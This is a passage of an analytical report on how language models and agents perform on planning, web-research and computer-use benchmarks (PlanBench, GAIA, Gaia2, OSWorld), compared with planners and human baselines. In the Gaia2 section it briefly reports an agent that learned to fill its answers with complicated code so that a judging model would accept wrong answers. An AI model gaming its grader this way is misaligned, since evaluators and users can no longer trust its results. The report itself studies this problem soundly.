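The first results were poor. With one worked example, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or 1%. A later version trained to follow instructions solved 6.8%, and GPT-4 reached 34.3% in 2023. Even after training on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with solutions, GPT-3 solved only about 20%.

Disguising the names in the problems cut even these scores to almost zero. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the plain problems but only 1 in Mystery Blocksworld, and none when random strings replaced the names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* later reported a variation in which the prompt explained what each disguised word meant in terms of blocks and hands. GPT-4 still scored only 10%, although it was good at translating between formats and so should have been able to translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back.

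Valmeekam and colleagues also tried passing VAL's error messages back to GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds so that it could correct its plans. They tested this on 50 Blocksworld and 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems that the model had previously failed. It eventually solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems but only 5 of the Mystery Blocksworld ones. A checker can therefore make a weak planner much more useful, but only if the model's initial plans are fairly good.

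By September 2024, the best ordinary language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems. This was still below the human figure of 78%, and none of the ordinary models solved even 5% of Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI then released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported its results about a week later. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added results for Logistics:

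| Problems | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 100% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 52.8% | 100% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random strings | 37.3% | 100% |
| Logistics | 94% | 100% |
| Logistics, random strings | 52% | 100% |

On plain Blocksworld, the only version with a human baseline, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than the people in the study, a clear lead even allowing for the small number of participants. It also did much better on the disguised problems than earlier models, which had solved almost none of them.

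The researchers nevertheless argued that these gains were not general or robust. When random strings replaced the names, o1-preview lost about 60% of its Blocksworld successes, even though the problems and the correct moves stayed the same. Its score on Mystery Blocksworld also dropped from 52.8% to 41.6% when the prompt included a worked example, which ought to have helped.

o1-preview also did much worse on longer problems. The original problems have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. On 110 larger ones, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary names. Most of its successes were on plans of fewer than 28 steps. A longer plan offers more chances for a mistake, but a constant error rate per step doesn't explain a drop this large. At a constant rate, a model that gets 97.8% of six-step plans right should get about 90% of 30-step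 plans right. The model must have become less accurate at each step as the problems grew.

The team also tested whether o1-preview could identify problems that have no solution. They took 100 solvable problems and added an impossible condition to each goal, for example that C must be on D while D is on C. The model correctly labelled 27% of these impossible, gave an empty answer to 19%, and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. With random strings, it identified only 16%, and it wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. It also sometimes gave justifications for its wrong answers, in one case that A counted as being on C because A was on B and B was on C.

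o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and its plans were not guaranteed to be correct. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), a study of six planning tasks, found that o1 models produced more optimal plans than GPT-4 but still broke the stated rules.

This was strong evidence about o1-preview but weaker evidence of a general limit on reasoning models. The researchers noted that OpenAI seemed to have restricted how much o1-preview could reason about each problem, which might have lowered its scores. A model that fails at 30 steps because it stops reasoning too early may improve quickly when its developer lets it reason for longer.

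### Models against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported much stronger results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles with robots (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic) and coordinating planetary rovers (Rovers).

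These problems are much larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld ones have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, and some of the plans planners found for them are over 1,000 steps long.

Each model got one attempt per problem and could not use tools. The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked every answer, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

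The baselines were three leading planners: LAMA, which many earlier studies used, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 360, first with ordinary names and then with random strings.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Successes lost |
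|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | none |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any single planner when the names were meaningful, and almost as many as the best planner when they were not. Each successive OpenAI model solved more problems than the last, from none for GPT-3.5 to 205 for GPT-5. The models wrote some valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5 for the lift problem. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models necessarily break down after a few dozen steps.

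The lead over the planners is uneven, however:

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
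| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and fewer in the other four. It did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans tend to repeat the same pattern of actions, but solved only about half as many Rovers problems as Scorpion Maidu. The planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three in each domain would solve 253 problems, eight more than Gemini.

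In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works and requires hardly any search, but it can make the plan much longer than necessary. With hundreds of blocks, the main difficulty is carrying out the procedure without a mistake, which earlier models could not do. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for the shortest plan. Finding it is a much harder problem, on which they say classical planners keep a decisive advantage.

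The last column of the table concerns a weakness of obfuscation. Google's models show some of their reasoning, and the researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which familiar problem the random strings disguised. For example, it could identify Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. It might then have drawn on solutions it had seen in training.

Recognizing the domains can't account for most of the model's success, though. The number of problems it solved fell by seven both in the four domains that it never identified (from 141 to 134) and in the four that it did (from 104 to 97).

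Gemini 3.1 Pro produced many more reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which a model does its intermediate work, when problems were obfuscated, and it sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000. The planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one ordinary processor core. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the study whose size is public, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The researchers estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, so a planner remains the sensible choice for a problem already written in PDDL.

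These results counter much of the earlier case against language models. The best model now handles both long plans and unfamiliar names far better than o1-preview did. But Corrêa and colleagues did not include unsolvable problems or a human baseline. A model also still can't guarantee that its plan is valid, so users need a checker like VAL.

### Tests on which models still did poorly

Two other recent papers reach much gloomier conclusions, partly because they tested older or smaller models. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2026) break planning into separate skills and ask open-ended questions about each. On most of these tasks, nearly all the models scored below 65%. They conclude that even leading models are still far from reasoning reliably about planning. But the paper first appeared in March 2025, and the strongest of its 15 models was o1-preview, according to Papernotes'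 summary, *ACPBench Hard*. That model dates from September 2024, so the scores don't conflict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in 2026.

The individual tasks are still informative. Kokel and colleagues ask, for instance, how an action changes the state, whether a given fact can ever become true, and which actions are currently possible. In the starting state of the three-block example, the possible actions are unstacking C from A and picking up B. Models failed almost completely at identifying the possible actions, which seems surprising for such a basic task.

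Yet a model can be bad at listing all the possible actions and still write valid plans, because a single plan needs only one possible action at each step. Such a model would be a poor component for a larger search program, which needs the whole list to search through alternatives.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower test that reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player walks to the box and pushes it to the goal, so there is nothing to choose and only the number of moves matters. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and each appeared in four orientations. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and two OpenAI models from August 2025, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b. All three had trouble once the solution required more than about 25 to 30 moves.

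The researchers' own evidence points mainly to counting errors, although they interpreted the result as a sign of a basic limit on planning ahead. An answer was correct only if it matched the one shortest solution exactly, so a single miscounted square made it wrong. If a model had a 3% chance of losing count at each square, it would solve a 25-square corridor 47% of the time and a 100-square corridor 5% of the time. The models also did worse on vertical corridors, where the map spreads over many lines of text.

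When Monti and colleagues let GPT-5-mini use a planning program, its results improved only modestly. The model usually wrote a description that the program could read, but the description often didn't match the corridor in the task, and the program couldn't correct that mistake.

Corrêa and colleagues gave their models PDDL, which lists every location by name. This may be one reason those models managed much longer plans. Sokoban was still among their weakest domains, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 15 of 45 problems. Monti and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that their corridors are trivial for people, but did not test anyone. They also warn that results from corridors may not carry over to richer planning problems.

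Work from the second half of 2026 has mostly used Blocksworld to study smaller models or test new methods. In August, *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) used four PlanBench domains, including Mystery Blocksworld, to evaluate a way of training models with feedback from planning software. *EvoPlan* (2026), from July, reports that language models planning directly solved no problems in either disguised version of Blocksworld. Its own system used the open models Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The misleading words made Qwen3-32B reason at greater length, much as random strings did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to do well.

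In the most careful of these studies, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi renamed a growing share of the terms in the same Blocksworld problems. The proportion of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% when every name was new. The model attempted a plan every time, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible as more terms were renamed. Since the problems and their shortest solutions never changed, the names alone must have caused the drop. But a model that solves only 67.5% of plain Blocksworld problems is probably well behind the best reasoning models, so its results are a poor guide to how much renaming would affect them.

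## 2023 to 2026: GAIA and questions that need research and tools

In November 2023, a team from Meta, the AI company Hugging Face and the open-source project AutoGPT released GAIA. Most of its 466 questions require the test-taker to look up facts, whereas PlanBench problems supply every fact needed. Mialon and colleagues estimate, from the tools people used to answer the questions, that 355 require web browsing, 154 require code or calculation, 138 involve images, sound or video, and 129 involve files such as spreadsheets and PDFs. Only 32 require no abilities beyond those of a plain language model.

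GAIA tests reading the web much more than acting on it. The team did not want assistants to post comments or book meetings on real websites, so the questions require no action on a website beyond clicking.

### Long searches with short answers

Every answer is a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. The standard prompt tells the assistant to report its thoughts and finish with a marked final answer that leaves out units, articles and abbreviations. A program compares this with the reference answer, ignoring small differences in format. In one published example, GPT-4 added up a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet and answered "$89706.00", which counted as correct although the reference answer had no dollar sign.

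GAIA gives no partial credit, so an assistant that makes one mistake near the end of a question scores the same as one that never attempts it. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a remembered fact counts as much as careful research.

The questions have three levels of difficulty. The 146 Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. The 245 Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and the 75 Level 3 questions can need any number of either. These limits are loose. One Level 1 question asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator who answered it for the published example recorded eight steps:

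1. Search for "nih" on Google.
2. Open the NIH website.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Narrow the results to clinical trials.
5. Open the trial on *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that its dates match the question.
7. Switch to the table view of the record.
8. Scroll down to "Actual Enrollment" and note the number, 90.

This took eight minutes. None of the steps is difficult, but a mistake at step 5 or 6 would produce a plausible number from the wrong trial.

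A Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, published on a given date. The test-taker must identify the astronaut who appears smaller, find that person's NASA astronaut group, and work out which member had spent the least time in space by August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876", the astronaut's surname and minutes in space.

Mialon and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary web search would reveal the answers. They typed the questions into a search engine and looked for the answers on the first page of results. They found them for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for none at the other levels.

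### Where the 92% comes from

The human figure is a by-product of quality control. Paid annotators from Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data, wrote most of the questions, and pairs of new annotators checked them. Mialon and colleagues report these results for 623 newly written questions:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both new annotators gave the writer's answer | 55% |
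| One did | 27% |
| Neither did | 18% |

A question was valid as written if both annotators agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Overall, 68% of the questions were valid, but only 47% at Level 3 were. The team repaired or removed the rest. The human score is the share of the new annotators' answers to the valid questions that were correct.

| Level | Human score | Average human time | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 |
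|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% |
| All | 92% | – | 15% |

The 92% human score excludes any question for which neither annotator found the writer's answer, whether the question was ambiguous or just too hard. At least one of the two annotators answered each remaining question correctly, so the score could not have fallen below 50%.

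The size of the effect depends on how difficult the questions were. Suppose that people have a probability *p* of answering a sound question correctly. Two annotators both fail with probability *(1 − p)²*, and the question drops out. Among the questions that remain, the expected human score is

*p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 ÷ (2 − p)*

This gives 67% for a question that half of people get right, well above the true 50%, and 91% for one that 90% get right. So if all the questions were about equally easy, the selection would have added less than a point to the 92% human score, but it could have added more if a minority of the questions were hard. The score also depended on how the team judged cases where one annotator disagreed with the question's writer. If the team decided the annotator had made a mistake, the human score fell, and if it decided the question was ambiguous, the question was left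 out of the score.

The human score excludes repaired questions. If the 623 questions were the whole pool, about 424 were valid as written, so around 40 of the final 466 needed repair and have no human result.

The annotators all lived in the United States and were better educated than the general population. Among those who wrote and checked the questions, 61% reported a bachelor's degree, 26% a master's and 17% a doctorate, so most or all had degrees (the figures add up to slightly more than 100%). The 92% is therefore an estimate of how educated, paid US residents score on questions that similar people wrote and approved. Such people may still be a reasonable standard for an assistant, since someone hiring a person to do research would probably want similar qualifications.

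### The 2023 claim about general AI

If anything, the 15% for GPT-4 overstates what it could do on its own. The version of ChatGPT with plugins (add-on tools for browsing or calculation) could not choose its own tools, so the researchers picked suitable ones for each question. AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 choose tools automatically, scored 14.4% at Level 1 and almost nothing at the higher levels.

Mialon and colleagues wrote that a system that solved GAIA "would represent a milestone in AI research". They connected the benchmark with two ideas about general AI. The first is that a system is general for a given length of time if, on most tasks, it beats most human experts who have that long to work. For GAIA, that time would be roughly 6 to 17 minutes. The second is a scale of AI capability. They argued that a system that solved GAIA would count as "competent" general AI on this scale, one level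 above ChatGPT.

The first connection is weak, because the annotators were not experts and answering factual questions is a small part of what people do in 17 minutes. Mialon and colleagues were more cautious elsewhere in the paper. Because all the questions are in English and many rely on English web pages, they called GAIA a first step and said nobody should treat it as general proof that assistants work.

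### From 15% to 93%

Much of the early progress came from *research agents*, which search the web, read what they find and search again. In December 2024, McKinney (2024) announced in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* that H2O.ai's agent had scored 65%. Two months later, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent built on o3 that works on a request for 5 to 30 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that it had set a new record on GAIA. Steel.dev's list of GAIA scores (2026) shows Deep Research at 67.36% with one attempt per question and 72.57% when it combined 64 attempts. The developers of Manus, another agent, soon reported a score of 86.5%.

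The Deep Research and Manus scores are for the public development questions, whose answers anyone can download. Scores on the hidden test rose more slowly. H2O.ai reached 79.7% there in June 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *H2O.ai's h2oGPTe Sets World Record for Agentic AI Accuracy* (2025). By April 2026 two systems, one from Alibaba Cloud and one from a Chinese group called openJiuwen, had reached 92.36%, just above the human score.

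The highest score on GAIA's official leaderboard as of 28 July 2026 was 93.36%, from an entry dated 3 June. The system comes from CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. The leaderboard lists four models in it: Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The first is a small NVIDIA model that sends each part of a task to a suitable tool or a larger model.

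*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes a somewhat different mixture, with Claude for reasoning, Google's Gemini for images and OpenAI's models where useful. The company trained no model of its own. A small team spent five months and about $30,000 on the harness, which checks every step on the assumption that the model's output is wrong. The harness also has fallbacks for anything that might fail, including seven methods of fetching a web page, tried in turn.

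| Level | People | CustomGPT.ai, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 97.85% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 91.82% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 87.76% |
| All | 92% | 93.36% |

CustomGPT.ai reports 89.80% for Level 3, or 44 of 49 questions instead of 43. Its figure is probably right, since only 44 fits the overall result of 281 out of 301. The system leads people by only four or five questions, well within the margin of error, and most of that lead comes from the easiest questions.

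The system answers GAIA's questions about as well as the annotators did, but the company spent several months building it with this test in mind, and the annotators had no such preparation. The rules allow a system to use several models, because Mialon and colleagues wanted to evaluate whole systems rather than single models. But this makes the result weak evidence about whether any one model has reached human level on GAIA. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both about ten months old when the system set its record.

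### The same questions under common conditions

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests different models in the same harnesses and records what each run costs. For GAIA, it uses the 165 public development questions. In January 2026, its results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 first with 64.85%, far below the best entries on the official leaderboard.

The models explain part of the gap, since the newest on the page dated from August 2025. The harness also matters a great deal. With the same high reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24% in Princeton's general-purpose harness and 35.76% in another. The two runs cost about the same, $122 and $114, so spending doesn't explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in the record system, scored no higher than 28.48% on this page, less than half of what the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored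 in Princeton's harness.

The Princeton conditions may also lower some models' scores, because they limited reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, even at the high setting. The leaderboard is therefore better for comparing models and harnesses than for estimating how well the best possible system would do.

By June 2026 the same group had added measures of reliability. *Benchmark: GAIA* covers 15 agents whose accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%. The researchers ran each agent repeatedly and scored the consistency of its outcomes, with 1 as the best score. An agent scores well if it tends to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong from run to run.

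Outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. The most accurate agent scored 0.84, but so did the least accurate, which was wrong nearly all the time, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. Agents with similar accuracy can also differ a lot in consistency. One with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.84, while another with 62.8% scored 0.60. A user who asked the second agent the same questions again would get noticeably different results.

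The researchers also reworded the prompts and compared the agents' stated confidence with their results. The agent with 68.5% accuracy ranked first for overall reliability, just ahead of the one with 79.2%. The two had equally consistent outcomes, but the less accurate agent scored higher on a broader measure of consistency (0.81 against 0.75). Its stated confidence was also a somewhat better guide to whether it was right, which matters to someone who can't check the answers. These results have no human baseline, because no annotator answered the same question twice.

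### Best runs, public answers and changing web pages

Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs in their own tests where they could, but the official leaderboard shows each system's best run. The human figure is an average of single attempts. If an agent's score varies by a point or two between runs, its best run could easily be a point above its average, which would account for most of the lead over people. Combining 64 attempts raised Deep Research's score by five points, which shows how much repetition can help, although this method differs from choosing the best complete run.

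Teams can also submit improved versions of the same system. Steel.dev's list includes four versions of one agent, JoinAI, with scores rising from 86.71% to 90.7%. The team learns from each result whether its changes helped on these 301 questions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions. The ARC-AGI-1 organisers had the same problem with their private tasks.

Contamination is a bigger concern for the development questions, whose answers an agent could find while browsing. The leaderboard's organisers ask people not to repost these questions or train on them. They have also closed the leaderboard for this set because it was "no longer informative".

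The hidden test is safer, but its questions are public and only the answers are secret. At the annotators' average pace, one person could answer all 301 questions in a little over 50 hours and produce a key that was about 92% correct. Submissions must list answers but need not include reasoning, so the organisers could not easily detect that a team had used such a key. There is no sign that any leading team did this. CustomGPT.ai reports that it blocked its system from GAIA's datasets and required it to use live tools before answering.

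The web also changes, so annotators chose sources that seemed likely to last and often put a date in the question. One question about the fat content of ice cream, for example, specifies US standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". The date protects the reference answer but makes the question less natural, since few people would ask about an old version of a page. Mialon and colleagues expected some questions to stop working as pages disappeared and suggested replacing broken ones every year.

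It is unclear how many of GAIA's reference answers are now wrong or impossible to find. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found major faults in about a quarter of tasks across 168 benchmarks, but GAIA was not among the agent benchmarks it audited. The highest-scoring system missed only 20 hidden questions. If even a handful of those are faulty, GAIA is close to saturated, and a better system has very little room to score higher.

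### Gaia2

In September 2025, Meta introduced Gaia2, a successor to GAIA, in *ARE* (2025), along with the simulation software it runs on. Gaia2 replaces the web with a simulated smartphone, so changing web pages are no longer a problem. The phone has 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and taxi booking, filled with consistent data for a fictional owner.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios in seven groups. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are altered versions that add random faults or put other AI agents in charge of the apps. The most important change from GAIA is that time keeps passing while the agent thinks. Messages arrive and friends change their plans, so an agent that thinks too long can miss its chance to act.

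| Ability | Example | GPT-5, high effort | Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Search | Find the city where most of the owner's friends live | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Ambiguity | Schedule daily yoga, and ask if anything clashes | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptability | Arrange a property viewing, then change it if the friend suggests another time | 40.4% | 42.1% |
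| Time | Ask colleagues who will order the taxi, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Noise | Handle tasks despite failing tools and irrelevant messages | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Working with other agents | Do a search through agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Overall | – | 42.1% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 did best on search, the part most like the original GAIA. It failed every Time scenario, largely because it was slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during its reasoning, its score on those scenarios rose to 34.4%.

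Scoring is also more complicated than in GAIA. A program compares every action that changes something on the phone, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. A language model judges the parts that can vary, such as the wording of a message. The program's results matched human judgements on 98% of 450 test runs. An earlier version was easier to fool. When the researchers used it to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code that led the judging model to accept wrong answers. GAIA doesn't have this weakness because its answers are short and must match almost exactly.

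GPT-5 was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, but the newest entry was from September 2025 and all the scores are self-reported. The 42.1% therefore reflects models from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably score considerably higher.

Gaia2 has no measured human baseline. Froger and colleagues state that an average annotator can solve every task, though more slowly than any of the models, partly because people had to use the simulation's own interface. The lack of a baseline matters most for the Time scenarios, where an action counts only if it comes between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the right moment, so people who work slowly might fail some of them too.

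## 2024 to 2026: OSWorld and operating a computer

OSWorld tests whether an agent can carry out requests on a real desktop, such as turning a video the right way up or filling in a spreadsheet. By contrast, a system can answer every GAIA question without changing anything on a computer. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld with several partners in April 2024.

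The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu. They use the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and slide programs. Of these tasks, 268 need one application and 101 need several. Nine computer science students, all of whom co-wrote the paper, spent about 1,800 hours building and checking the tasks.

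### From a request to a score

Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the test software can reset to a saved state. Many tasks begin partway through some work, with a document or web page already open.

At every step the agent receives a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both. The accessibility tree is a text description of the buttons, menus and other on-screen elements, which operating systems provide for assistive software. The agent replies with a line of code that controls the mouse or keyboard. For example, `click(300, 540, button='right')` right-clicks a point 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The agent can also output WAIT, DONE or, if it judges the task impossible, FAIL.

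In one task, the user wants to get rid of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The request never mentions cookies, so the agent has to work out what the user means. A successful run could go like this:

1. The test software restores the virtual machine and prepares the browser.
2. The agent receives the request and the first screenshot.
3. It opens Chrome's settings, finds the list of data that websites have stored, searches for Amazon and deletes the entries.
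4. It outputs DONE.
5. A script copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone.

Only the final state counts, so any other way of deleting the cookies would also pass. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for the benchmark. Some compare a saved spreadsheet with a reference file, and others read a program's settings. The functions check for the result the user asked for and mostly ignore other changes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do unnecessary damage while completing a task without losing points.

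### Thirty tasks that nobody can do

The 30 impossible tasks require features that a program no longer has or never had, and an agent gets credit for one only if it outputs FAIL. Xie and colleagues took the tasks from questions by real users, who are often wrong about what their software can do. Ten involve GIMP, five VS Code and five the operating system, and the rest are spread across the other programs.

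This rule also gives points to an agent that gives up too easily. An agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%. Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and input in 2024, and 21 scored lower than that.

### How the students did

For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. The table compares the students' results with those of GPT-4, the best system in the 2024 paper.

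| Category | Tasks | Students | GPT-4, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 75.00% | 20.83% |
| Office programs | 117 | 71.79% | 3.58% |
| Browser, email and media player | 78 | 70.51% | 25.64% |
| VS Code and GIMP | 49 | 73.47% | 26.53% |
| Several applications | 101 | 73.27% | 2.97% |
| All | 369 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

The account of the study doesn't give the number of students or how many tried each task, but every percentage in the students' column corresponds to a whole number of tasks: 18 of 24, 84 of 117, 55 of 78, 36 of 49 and 74 of 101. These add up to 267 of 369, or 72.36%. The human baseline therefore almost certainly comes from one recorded attempt per task, which leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

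The median task took 112 seconds, but many took 15 minutes or more. Students succeeded on 84.91% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of those that took longer. Part of the drop comes from the grouping itself, because Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long people needed, and people who get stuck take longer.

The students' score of 72.36% does not represent expert performance. They had to look for the menu that adjusts brightness in GIMP, for example, which someone who edits images in the program every week would already know. Under the same conditions, the students scored 88% on 100 simpler tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses only websites.

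The students' score is not a ceiling on human performance either. Before release, two authors who had not written a given task tried it, and the team fixed the tasks that turned out to be unclear or impossible, so people who know the software can probably do most of the tasks that the students failed. Some of the students' failures may also have been correct work that a faulty script rejected.

### Sensible plans and inaccurate clicks

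GPT-4 achieved its 12.24% using only the accessibility tree, with no screenshots. Models that worked from screenshots alone, as a person does, scored at most 5.80%. All systems had a limit of 15 steps per task.

The agents' main difficulty was clicking in the right place. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had written a detailed and correct plan. A wrong click could open a pop-up or an unrelated program, and the agents seldom recovered.

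They also did much worse when the layout of the screen changed. The researchers took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded about half the time, then moved or shrank the windows or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. These changes cut its success rate by 60% to 80%.

### The repair of July 2025

The team had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but outside users still found many faults. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems. The reports came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which were testing their own agents.

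Many of the faults arose because websites had changed their layout, removed a feature that a task relied on, or started to block automated visitors. Other tasks were vague, such as one that asked for a purple background when the grading script accepted only certain purples.

Scripts also rejected correct answers that nobody had foreseen. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The repaired script accepts the result whether or not the spacing of the empty line has changed too. An agent could also do some tasks that the team had labelled impossible, for instance by installing an extension in VS Code.

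The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, has the same tasks, and XLANG Lab tried to change the scripts rather than the wording. The lab also began running other teams' agents itself and publishing those results separately from self-reported ones. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, and many scores therefore cover 361 tasks.

XLANG Lab did not report retesting people. Its announcement compares the new scores with a human level of about 72% "from our original study". A new group of students would probably score higher on the repaired tasks, because scripts that no longer reject correct work help people as well as machines. Comparisons since July 2025 therefore favour the machines by an unknown amount, since they match machine scores on the repaired tasks with human scores on the faulty ones.

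### Past 72.36%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026, gives the step limit and number of runs for each entry. The table starts with the 2024 result on the original tasks, then lists some of the main entries from the leaderboard.

| Date | System | Step limit | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 15 | not stated | 12.24% |
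| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 100 | 2 | 30.5% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 1 | 41.4% |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 (harness with o3) | 150 | 1 | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 1 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 (harness, ten attempts per task) | 100 | 1 | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent (harness with Claude Opus 4.5) | 100 | 1 | 74.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 1 | 72.1% |
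| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 1 | 73.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 2 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (harness) | 100 | 1 | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 1 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 1 | 86.0% |

Which system first beat the students depends on the rules. Agent S3 passed the students' score of 72.36% in December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. With one attempt per task, as the students apparently had, it averaged 66.0% over five runs. HIPPO Agent passed the students' score in February 2026 with one attempt per task, using an elaborate harness that could also run code.

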